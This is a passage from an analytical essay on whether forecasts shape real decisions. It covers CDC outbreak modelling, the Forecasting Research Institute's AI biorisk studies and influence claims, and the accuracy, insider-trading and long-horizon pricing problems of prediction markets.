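CDC made forecasting a permanent function by creating the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics. It announced the centre in August 2021, with about $200 million from that year's pandemic relief law, and opened it in April 2022. The centre has stayed open through the staff and budget cuts that Huang (2025) describes in *Months of tumult and waves of staff cuts take a toll*. In 2026 CDC listed the centre's new assessments of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, measles in South Carolina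 and the coming respiratory season. CDC may have less money to support the centre, since its 2027 budget request would cut core funding from $6.7 billion to $5.5 billion.

Much of the centre's published work on outbreaks consists of scenarios. Bosse and colleagues distinguish a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a scenario model, which shows what could happen under stated assumptions. As with conditional forecasts, nobody can score a scenario whose assumptions never come true. Estimating what a measure would achieve, the quantity *e* in the cost-loss rule, requires a model that compares outcomes with and without the measure.

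CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2024) used both expert forecasts and a model of the effects of vaccination. Metaculus helped the agency question 19 experts, hold a workshop on their disagreements and collect revised answers. The experts gave a 54% chance that the combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV (a common respiratory virus) would be within 20% of the previous winter's, 28% that it would be lower and 18% that it would be higher. The model used the experts' estimates of vaccine effectiveness. It estimated that flu vaccination at 41% effectiveness would prevent 21% of flu admissions with high uptake and 16% with low uptake. A health department could use these estimates, but not the forecast of the peak, to judge what it would gain from a vaccination drive.

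The combined peak was 19.3 admissions per 100,000 people, 8% below the previous winter's, so the outcome forecast as most likely occurred. But CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* also reports that the flu season was the first of high severity since 2017–18. The experts had expected a flu peak similar to or lower than the previous winter's, and low COVID-19 and RSV peaks offset that error in the combined peak. The forecast would have served a hospital well in planning its total number of beds, but not in ordering flu drugs. The evaluation doesn't report what any hospital did.

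### The measles outbreak in a Chicago shelter

*Real-Time Use of a Dynamic Model*, by Masters, Holmdahl and colleagues, is the most detailed account of modelling during an outbreak. It describes a model that Chicago requested from CDC when measles broke out in a migrant shelter. In March 2024 the shelter housed 1,877 people, some in rooms of 500 or more. The city learned of a suspected case on 4 March, began searching for cases and vaccinating residents on 8 March, and had given 882 doses by 10 March.

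CDC already had a measles model from its 2021 work on outbreaks among people evacuated from Afghanistan. The model moves each simulated resident from susceptible to exposed, infected and finally immune, with infections spreading between residents at random. The modellers ran it 10,000 times, kept the 100 runs that best matched the cases so far, and used the final totals of those runs as the forecast. They repeated this several times a week. The outbreak ended with 52 cases among residents.

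| Data up to | Cases so far | Forecast of final total | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 7 | 29 | 20–39 |
| 18 March | 18 | 38 | 31–41 |
| 25 March | 47 | 60 | 57–65 |
| 1 April | 51 | 60 | 58–63 |
| 8 April | 52 | 58 | 56–60 |

The forecasts improved, but the actual total fell outside the middle half of the runs all five times. A well-calibrated range would contain it about half the time. The ranges reflected only chance in who infected whom, not uncertainty about the model's settings. The model also ignored the city's transfer of 22 families to a quarantine hotel, which may explain why the later forecasts were too high. The table comes from rerunning the final version of the model on the data available at each date, so the city will have seen somewhat different numbers at the time.

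CDC also modelled what would have happened if the city had acted differently. Without a vaccination campaign or a search for cases, the chance of an outbreak of 100 or more was 69%. It was 1% with both measures starting on 8 March, and 8% with vaccination starting a week later. These results strongly support acting quickly, and other evidence has firmly established that the vaccine is effective. But the results can't have prompted the campaign, which ended before the first forecast in the table.

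City officials used the forecasts to set expectations and plan resources with other agencies and health care providers. The result most directly relevant to a decision was the model's estimate that one case would infect 25 people if nobody was immune, compared with the usual 12 to 18. The city cited this estimate, along with cases among residents who had received one dose, to argue for continued vaccination, including second doses, and to recommend that staff and essential visitors show proof of immunity. Second doses had to come at least 28 days after the first, so they could not begin before 5 April, the day after the last resident to fall ill developed a rash. They may have protected people against a later outbreak but could not have shortened this one.

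There is therefore good evidence that Chicago officials used a model and some evidence that it influenced later measures. There is no evidence of what the city would have recommended without the model, and staff from the CDC and the city's health department wrote the account together.

### Crowd forecasts of bird flu

Metaculus included avian flu in a series of public forecasts for the 2024–25 winter. It promised in *Launching the Respiratory Outlook 2024/25 Forecasting Series* to deliver the combined forecasts and the reasons behind them to public health officials. Open Philanthropy had separately paid Good Judgment Inc. for forecasts on H5N1.

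In one snapshot of Metaculus' *How many total human cases of H5 bird flu will CDC report* (2024), the median forecast for the United States over 2024 and 2025 was 165, with a middle range of 103 to 333. The actual total was 71. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) reports two deaths and traces 65 of the cases to cattle or poultry. Forecasters correctly thought a much larger outbreak, the more important question, was unlikely. A snapshot of Metaculus' *Will CDC report 10,000 or more H5 avian influenza cases* (2024) gave a 3.6% chance of at least 10,000 American cases before 2026. At the end of December 2024, traders put the chance of a bird flu pandemic in 2025 at 34%, according to Kalshi's *How likely is an H5N1 pandemic in 2025* (2024). The two events aren't identical, but an official deciding whether to order vaccine could easily have made a different decision depending on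 which forecast they used.

There is no public sign that CDC acted on the crowd's bird flu forecasts. Its August 2024 outlook, published before those questions opened, called the current risk to the general public low and gave no probability. Its evaluation of the season doesn't mention bird flu. Metaculus continued the series the next winter with some money from the National Science Foundation, and again aimed it at health officials.

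### What would carry over to a new pandemic

CDC had several advantages over the security platforms. Publishing forecasts was part of its job, so nobody had to persuade a sceptical analyst to cite them. New data each week quickly exposed bad forecasts. Health officials also had a known set of measures to choose from, and modellers could estimate the effect of each. An analyst forecasting a coup usually has no such set, and no comparable way to estimate the effect of a diplomatic warning.

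A new disease would weaken the last advantage most. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 9* (2026), a training session, explains why short-term forecasts work for measles in a shelter or evacuation centre. The population is defined, some cases are confirmed, and vaccination rates and the way the disease spreads are known. In the first weeks of a new pandemic, officials would have the confirmed cases and little else. A model of border or school closures would then mostly reflect the assumptions built into it.

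A forecasting hub's organisation would carry over to a new epidemic better than its accuracy. The COVID-19 hub had four models forecasting deaths at the start of the period Cramer and colleagues studied, and an average of 41 in 2021. A hub that already has teams, a format and a baseline could start sooner. Expert judgement might fill some of the gap before the models are ready. *Chimeric forecasting* describes a panel of disease modellers who began forecasting COVID-19 in February 2020, predicted confirmed cases accurately a week ahead and gave early warning of how severe the pandemic would be.

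Even a good hub forecasts only epidemics that have already begun, and only a few weeks ahead. That can help a hospital arrange staff or a city time a vaccination campaign. But governments have to decide on vaccine factories and stockpiles years earlier, when they need to know how likely a pandemic is to start at all. The hubs' record gives no evidence about how well anyone can estimate that.

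## Checking use by AI companies, AI policymakers and funders

AI companies ought to be more receptive to forecasters than intelligence agencies were. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, was optimistic in his 2026 reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* because AI company leaders tend to be comfortable with numbers and face unusual uncertainty about what their own products will soon be able to do. He also listed people and organisations that the institute's work had already influenced, but he could describe few of the cases in detail.

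### What outsiders can check

| What Rosenberg claimed | What is public |
|---|---|
| Forecasts informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the capabilities that will trigger extra safeguards | The policies, but Rosenberg named no company or clause |
| The institute advised senior US national security officials, and its ForecastBench results interested them | Nothing |
| It informed research at US and UK agencies and gave presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's science and technology department | The names of the three bodies, but no document or decision |
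| The 2022 tournament partly inspired a call for better AI benchmarks | The call, which Rosenberg says cites the tournament |
| Major reports for policymakers cite the institute, including the International AI Safety Report | The reports |

Rosenberg blamed confidentiality for the gaps. His explanation is believable, because companies and security officials seldom let advisers describe their decisions. He said the institute had shown its case studies to its funders and asked them to judge the studies' value. The institute also sets targets for citations in prominent publications, and Rosenberg hopes to publish more of the cases.

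One reader was not satisfied, and argued that the burden of proof lies with the organisations that receive the money and that informing a policy is an achievement only if the policy improved. Rosenberg agreed with the second point. The essay's author also wanted estimates of how much money each changed decision was worth and how much the forecasts had raised the probability of the change, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the private cases.

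Private evidence can be enough for a funder deciding how to spend its own money, but it can't settle a public dispute, because nobody else can check what the company or agency would have done without the forecast. Coefficient Giving was also not an independent judge, since it was both the institute's main funder and one of the users on Rosenberg's list. It closed the Forecasting Fund without explaining why, so readers can't infer its view of the cases from the closure.

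The Swift Centre's claims raise the same difficulty. Its representative wrote that it had worked with leading AI companies to inform their decisions, was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, and would soon second someone to an influential committee, but did not name the companies, minister, policy or committee. Another participant pointed out that AI companies pay the Forecasting Research Institute for forecasts to use in their safety planning. Payment is better evidence of use than attendance at a presentation, because a company with no use for the forecasts would have little reason to buy them. But the sums are small for such companies, which may also value being able to say they consulted independent forecasters.

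In early 2026 the Swift Centre published forecasts for five AI scenarios and invited people to turn them into four-page advice of the kind that British officials write for ministers. It received 29 entries, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and India's exposure to a crash in the chip market, and promised to help the people who wrote the best ones reach decision-makers. The centre's director argued that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so a finished draft is more useful than a survey of the risks. The director wrote about the competition too early to report whether any official had used an entry.

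### One citation and one set of policies

The institute's citation in the International AI Safety Report is easy to confirm. In a foreword, the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, credits the institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with research that let the report present more specific scenarios and forecasts. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advise its writers.

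*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the institute's work mainly in a chapter on what AI may be able to do by 2030. It reports the experts' forecasts that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, and that there is an even chance of AI solving 75% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by that year. It also cites a pilot study that asked whether AI progress might soon speed up so much that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts thought this 20% likely and superforecasters 8%.

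These forecasts add detail to a chapter built on four OECD scenarios, which range from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The report calls all four plausible, attaches no probabilities to them and makes no policy recommendations. The citation therefore shows that forecasts reached a document written for governments, the second of the five levels of evidence, but whether any official weighed them is unknown. The citation is also not clearly separate from the institute's contacts with the British government, because Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the department on Rosenberg's list, helped to run the report's secretariat.

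The claim about scaling policies is harder to check, but the companies' published reasoning gives some indication. Bengio and colleagues describe why three of them added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, also without definitive evidence of dangerous ability. A Google DeepMind model triggered an early warning under the company's own framework.

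In each case the trigger was the model's measured or suspected ability, with no estimate of how likely an epidemic was. This doesn't refute Rosenberg, because forecasters might have helped a company set a threshold or choose the safeguards attached to it without the published policy mentioning their role, though nobody can confirm this from the policies.

### The study of AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's most policy-relevant public work is a 2025 study of whether AI could help someone start an epidemic. The study's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a panel of 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity researchers at think tanks. More than half reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

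The panel estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and then gave new estimates on various assumptions. One assumption was that AI would equal the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists' answers were similar to the experts', whose medians were these:

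| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would cancel about nine tenths of the increase caused by AI. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average (0.85% of 100,000). The study therefore gives an estimate of *e*, the share of the loss that a precaution removes, which the security platforms almost never supplied.

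Oddly, though, the experts estimated a higher risk if AI passes a troubleshooting test than if half of non-experts can actually make influenza. They may have assumed that a model able to match top virologists could do much else, or they may have answered each question separately, without checking that the answers were consistent.

Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a companion estimate of similar size. Using historical cases and expert judgement, he concludes that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped an extra tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. He estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti advises the institute and co-wrote its study, so his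 estimate is not an independent check.

### What happened to the estimates

Most of the panel thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. An official who accepted the panel's risk estimates and dates would have planned to have safeguards ready about five years too late. The institute deserves some credit for running the test and publishing the result with the forecasts.

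In a later experiment, forecasters were wrong in the other direction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 people to predict how many in each group would finish all three tasks.

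| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Every group expected AI to help, but it made no detectable difference in the trial. Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least, although the groups were small enough that chance could explain some of the gap. Five of 76 people succeeded without AI and four of 77 succeeded with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. If AI had raised the true success rate to 10%, there would still have been about a one in ten chance of seeing four or fewer successes.

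Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass an exam about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. We can learn little about skilled attackers from either result, and the models in the trial are well behind those now available. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected the success rate with AI to rise to only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They were assuming slow progress, as they often did in their benchmark forecasts.

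The two surveys also happen to test conditional forecasts. The first panel's median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists by early 2026. AI had met that condition by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecaster in that survey put the risk of a slightly broader event at 0.3%, and at 0.2% after the trial. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and AI companies had added safeguards in the meantime, but it suggests that people overestimated how much the test result would alarm them. Anyone using conditional forecasts to plan should allow for that.

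Rosenberg did not point to a published policy that cites the study. The citations he listed on biological risk came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher. The study was clearly relevant to the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues name the difficulty of translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates as a main gap in the evidence on biological weapons. They mention that o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols but quote none of the panel's probabilities. They probably knew of the study, since Moulange was one of the writers and Righetti was a reviewer.

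### Whether low estimates weakened policy

In response to Rosenberg's claim of influence, one reader argued that the institute's advice may have made the companies' scaling policies worse, because superforecasters give such a low chance of human extinction from AI. The same reader thought the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the advice. The two complaints can't both be right, since advice that changed nothing did no harm.

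Rosenberg replied that the institute's work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, and that superforecasters and domain experts gave fairly close forecasts on these topics. The 2025 study supports this for biology, but Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower estimates than biorisk experts. The exception was a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 0.85%. Most of the cyber research was still private when Rosenberg replied.

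Low probabilities could have weakened a company's scaling policy if the company had used them to decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs protection. There is no public evidence that any company did this. The late forecast dates were a more immediate hazard. A company that trusted the panel would have expected to need its strongest biological safeguards in the 2030s, but three companies decided from their own tests that they needed them in 2025.

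### The funder's own use

Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks is the clearest public case of someone acting on the institute's work. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreement about AI's dangers had little to do with how quickly that happened. Both findings were reasons to fund harder tests whose results would inform the two sides. According to Rosenberg, the funder told the institute that the tournament had contributed to the call's launch and design.

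The tournament underestimated benchmark scores, which only strengthened the case for new tests, because the old ones stopped being useful sooner than expected. It is less clear how much difference the tournament made. Rosenberg says it only "partially inspired" the call, and rising AI scores would have given any funder reason to want harder benchmarks. The institute's main funder was also easier to persuade than a ministry.

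Coefficient Giving also commissioned research from the institute to guide its grants, but the results of that work are not public. One commenter said the funder's investigation of how hard cultured meat would be to produce had redirected millions of dollars towards better animal welfare projects. Another doubted that the change was in the right direction.

The funder also scored its staff's predictions about grants, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would have employees in two more European countries by a given date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 2,850 predictions staff had made by March 2022, of which they had marked 743 true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than answering 50% every time.

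A Brier score can be split into parts that show why it was so modest. The score equals

calibration error − discrimination + *b*(1 − *b*),

where discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and *b* is the share that happened, here 51%. The last term is therefore 0.25. Prieto reports a discrimination of 0.037, so the calibration error must have been about 0.004. Staff knew roughly how unsure to be but could seldom tell which grants would succeed, achieving about 15% of the discrimination that perfect forecasts would have had.

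Staff were overconfident when almost certain, as only slightly more than half of the events they rated above 90% happened. Only eight scored predictions fell in that range, but they should have included about one miss at most. Accuracy did not fall for longer-range predictions, perhaps because staff avoided distant questions that seemed too hard.

Even these results may overstate the staff's accuracy, since the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Although the funder believed in forecasting, its staff typically spent only seconds or minutes on each prediction. Prieto suspected that better scores would require much more time and was unsure whether it would be worth it.

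The benefits Prieto describes are clearer communication, a record of what staff had expected of each recipient, and practice at judging their own certainty. These are worth a few minutes' work, but showing that the forecasts also improved the choice of grants would require evidence that staff approved, changed or refused a grant because of a probability. The figures are more than four years old, so they describe how the funder worked before it had a forecasting team.

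### Influence through public argument

Forecasts can also change decisions by changing what the public and the AI industry expect. Rosenberg cited *AI 2027*, a scenario that inspired popular YouTube videos, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027, which he says shapes much of the company's work and its approach to governments. Rosenberg noted that 80,000 Hours bases some of its career advice on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. A Swift Centre forecaster thought that the US vice president had read *AI 2027*, but wasn't sure. The forecaster was not a neutral source, because the centre's forecasters had contributed to the scenario.

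*AI 2027* reached more people than any tournament, but it is weak evidence for funding forecasting platforms or panels. One of its authors wrote that he had moved away from scored forecasting because he saw more value in long, careful arguments that give people new ways to think about a problem. He still helps run the yearly AI forecasting survey, partly to show how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected. He thought some readers read too much into a few questions when they used the 2025 survey's rankings as a reason to listen to the people who came second and third.

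Nobody has counted how many people changed jobs because of a forecast, or estimated what difference their moves made. A career choice can depend heavily on whose forecast a person believes. Suppose a student who wants to work on AI safety is deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate, a choice that is hard to reverse. If the AI Futures Project is right, the most important decisions may come before the student graduates. Under the expert panel's forecasts, most students would have many years to use the degree.

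The essay's author worried that *AI 2027* would make people concerned about AI look like the boy who cried wolf. In the scenario, most staff at the fictional leading AI company can't contribute usefully by June 2027, and robots have spread across large parts of the ocean by early 2030. The essay's author expected such predictions to fail even with twice as much time, and offered to bet that robots would occupy less than a fifth of the ocean by the end of 2032. The scenario's author thought there was about a one in three chance that they would occupy at least that much.

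The author shared the worry about credibility but was unsure how serious it was. Most discussion he had seen compared the general direction of events with the scenario and did not treat each date as a promise. He thought many people would still give its authors some credit if AI replaced most of a leading company's researchers in 2030 instead of 2027. Even so, an argument broke out when readers learned that one of its authors had a later median date than the scenario's.

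The prediction about researchers looks less far-fetched now than when the critic attacked it, because in the project's November 2026 forecast, AI still replaces the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is wrong, the harm will depend on what people did in the meantime. A company that tightened its security early will have lost some money and can carry on. Someone who abandoned a degree, or an official who used political capital on an emergency law, may be much less willing to act on the next warning.

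## Judging prediction markets

Panels and forecasting platforms need a sponsor, while commercial exchanges earn money from customers' trades. The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which is regulated by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. If their prices were good estimates of the probability of wars, pandemics and AI disasters, philanthropists would have much less reason to pay for forecasts of these events.

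### How trading makes a price

Suppose a contract costs 63 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying it. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to profit by buying the opposite contract, which costs 37 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Their trades move the price until nobody wants to trade further.

In a prediction market, opinions count in proportion to the money behind them. Economists often assume that traders have logarithmic utility, so they value a given percentage gain in wealth equally however rich they are. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the event has probability *b* then buys *w*(*b* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) contracts at price *p*, where a negative number means betting against the event. Purchases and sales balance when *p* equals the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth.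 If one trader has $800 and believes 30%, and two others have $100 each and believe 50% and 80%, the price is 37 cents, while the unweighted average of their beliefs is 53%. The weighting helps if the richest trader got rich by forecasting well.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) credits this result to the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz and sets it against an objection from Charles Manski. Suppose traders have equal budgets, don't mind risk, and bet everything whenever they disagree with the price. A price of 60 cents then shows only that 60% of them think the chance is higher than 60%. The average belief across all traders could be 37%, if those traders believe 61% and the rest believe 0%, or 84%, if those traders are certain and the rest believe 59%. Theory alone can't establish that a price is a good probability,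 so the evidence has to come from the markets' track record.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In *Policy Markets*, the economist Hanson distinguishes markets meant to inform a decision from those meant for hedging or entertainment. In 2003 he helped design a market of the first kind for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, describes plans to open it that autumn with contracts on Middle Eastern countries' economic health, civil stability, military disposition and dealings with the United States. Other contracts would cover global subjects such as deaths from terrorism. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, one possible question was whether American forces would leave a given country within two years.

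The designers wanted to collect conditional knowledge. An expert on Jordan might not know how long Iraq would resist an American invasion, but have a good idea whether the Jordanian monarchy would survive a long war there. Traders could therefore bet on one event given another. This created so many possible bets that even 10,000 traders would rarely find someone to take the other side. Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts trades at it. In laboratory tests with students, it outperformed a conventional market that offered only bets on single events.

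The government would have covered the Policy Analysis Market's losses to get the information it produced. Intelligence agencies would have had a continuously updated price on events such as a coup in Yemen, according to *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney 2004).

The Pentagon cancelled the market in late July 2003, a day after its announcement, when politicians and columnists attacked it as betting on death. John Poindexter, the retired admiral who headed the project, resigned. The official list of contracts never included assassinations. Looney thought terrorists were unlikely to make much money by betting on their own attacks, because the plan kept bets small.

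He took doubts about accuracy more seriously. Supporters of such markets often cited the 1986 Challenger disaster, when investors quickly marked down the shares of the company that had made the faulty part. But when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investors marked down that company's successor most, and insulation made by another firm later came under suspicion. Since the Policy Analysis Market never opened, nobody knows whether its prices would have been accurate.

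### What people trade on

Commercial trading has grown a great deal since then. Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $26 billion of trades in May 2026 and $53 billion in July. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes the increase mostly to sport. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports a total of $19.46 billion for one week that September, 80.5% of it on Kalshi. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) takes its figure of $123.6 billion from a16z crypto, an investment firm with an interest in the industry's growth. That figure counts contracts at their $1 face value, so a contract bought for 3 cents counts as a dollar.

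Little of this money concerns public decisions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) classified the 16.8 billion contracts traded on Kalshi to the end of 2025. Sport made up 76%, politics 13%, and cryptocurrency and finance about 4% each. The rest were on weather and entertainment. Polymarket had proportionally more politics and cryptocurrency. Le's categories don't include war, disease or AI. Bets on official economic statistics were only 1–2% of trading on the two exchanges in the spring of 2026, according to The Economist (2026).

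Elections attract more trading, especially presidential ones. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $2.7 billion traded on the 2026 midterms, $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections and already about $3 billion on 2028. Traders also bet on wars in the news. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports more than $832 million in trading on a group of contracts about the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. But money follows public attention, so a neglected risk will probably attract little trading.

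### How accurate the prices are

Markets have done well on elections. Maresca cites a comparison across five American presidential elections in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, were closer to the result than 74% of 964 polls. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that every market forecast of the national presidential race beat every poll-based model. On control of the House of Representatives, however, someone using the model from the polling site FiveThirtyEight could have earned 32 cents per dollar betting against Kalshi. Kalshi's markets on single House districts, which ran for only six days and drew little money, were also less accurate.

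The best evidence of value to officials comes from central banking. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) tested Kalshi's forecasts of American interest rates, inflation and unemployment. Since 2022, the most likely outcome on Kalshi the day before each Federal Reserve meeting had always been right, a significant improvement on the futures market. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the professionals the New York Fed surveys. Kalshi beat the usual consensus forecast of headline inflation and matched the consensus on core inflation and unemployment.

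Kalshi's prices also update continuously and show a whole range of outcomes, including for some statistics that no other financial market covers. Diercks, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, and his co-authors recommend these prices to policymakers. Their paper doesn't represent the Board's views, and they cite no decision that changed because of the prices.

Prices are less reliable the further away the event is. Le measured this by fitting the log-odds of the outcome to the log-odds of the price, the same method bot-makers use to recalibrate their forecasts. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%. The table converts Le's slopes for Kalshi into the chance that a 70-cent price would imply if the slope were the only correction needed.

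| Subject | 1–2 days before the market closed | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% |
| Sport | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 74% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 69% |

The same error makes small chances look larger than they are. Under Le's slope for politics, a 10-cent contract more than a month from closing corresponds to about a 2% chance, so an official who read the price as a probability would overestimate the risk fivefold.

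*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) tested Polymarket as an early warning of war. Polymarket advertised 90.4% accuracy one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve "no", so prices that stay low can score well even if they miss most of the events that happen. The paper checked prices one day before the first news report of 208 surprise events in conflicts, such as strikes, and found that only 56% were above 50 cents. For 51 scheduled central bank decisions, prices were right every time.

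Prediction markets did better at forecasting that the United States would strike Iran in 2026 than at forecasting when. A week before the strike on 28 February, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but gave it only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of coming by the end of February if it came that year. Across all the contracts with several deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing.

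Still, a 50-cent cut-off is too strict a test for many officials. Under the cost-loss rule, an embassy that should send staff home at a 5% risk of war had reason to act at a price of 20 cents. Fan and colleagues recommend reading the contracts for all the deadlines together, which gave more reliable warnings than any single contract.

### Inside information and manipulation

People with secret information can profit by trading on it. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike on Iran, mostly by betting on the exact deadline. In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about the American operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* describes this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on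 a prediction market. The CFTC also brought an enforcement action.

The problem goes well beyond one soldier. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study that flagged 1,950 Polymarket accounts as possible insiders and found that about 3% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the truth. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) cites research that found hundreds of millions of dollars in anomalous profits from bets on corporate announcements, regulatory decisions and military operations. Employees of AI companies face the same temptation, because they know release dates and test results before the public does.

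In his original argument for prediction markets, Hanson welcomed informed traders because their bets make prices more accurate. When the bets draw on military secrets, though, the price would alert the target of an operation as well as friendly analysts. Insiders also haven't made Polymarket a dependable source of warnings so far. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts profited from timing, but that no group's trades helped to predict an event within days once the current price was known.

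Traders can also manipulate prices. Diercks and colleagues cite research by Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea showing that markets can stay reliable under manipulation, because better-informed traders can profit by correcting the price when a manipulator overpays. Thin markets are easier to manipulate because they may have too few of these traders. Wash trading, in which linked accounts trade with each other without changing what they own, can also make a market look more active than it is. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the conflict markets they studied as wash trades.

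State and local authorities have concentrated on gambling. Gouker (2026) reports in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* that New York City Council investigators found deceptive marketing to young people, who also lost disproportionately large amounts. The council scheduled a 14 December 2026 hearing on new rules. Utah moved to dismiss criminal charges against Kalshi. Limits on advertising may protect customers, but they won't make the prices of contracts on catastrophes more accurate.

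### Why rare, distant risks suit markets badly

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years and the market price is 3 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" at 97 cents and expects to get back 99 cents. The profit is about 2% over ten years, or 0.2% a year. The trader would earn more from a government bond, so the price stays too high.

A prediction market on an unlikely, distant event can be far off without giving informed traders a reason to correct it. If the winning side is paid $1 in ten years and the chance of "yes" is 1%, "no" will be worth 99 cents on average. When a safe bond pays 4% a year, that is worth about 67 cents today. Traders who know the odds and demand the bond's return won't pay more than that for "no", so "yes" could cost up to 33 cents without them betting against it. They would buy "yes" only below about 0.7 cents.

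Market prices can understate the probability of a nearly certain outcome because buyers must wait for their money. For months, "no" on Polymarket's question of whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 cost around 96 cents (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*). Few traders can have thought the chance of a return was 4%, but a buyer had to lock money away for most of the year to earn about 4.2%. Gebele and Matthes model a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. Nearly certain contracts looked more underpriced the further they were from settlement, and adjusting for the discount removed 48–88% of that pattern.

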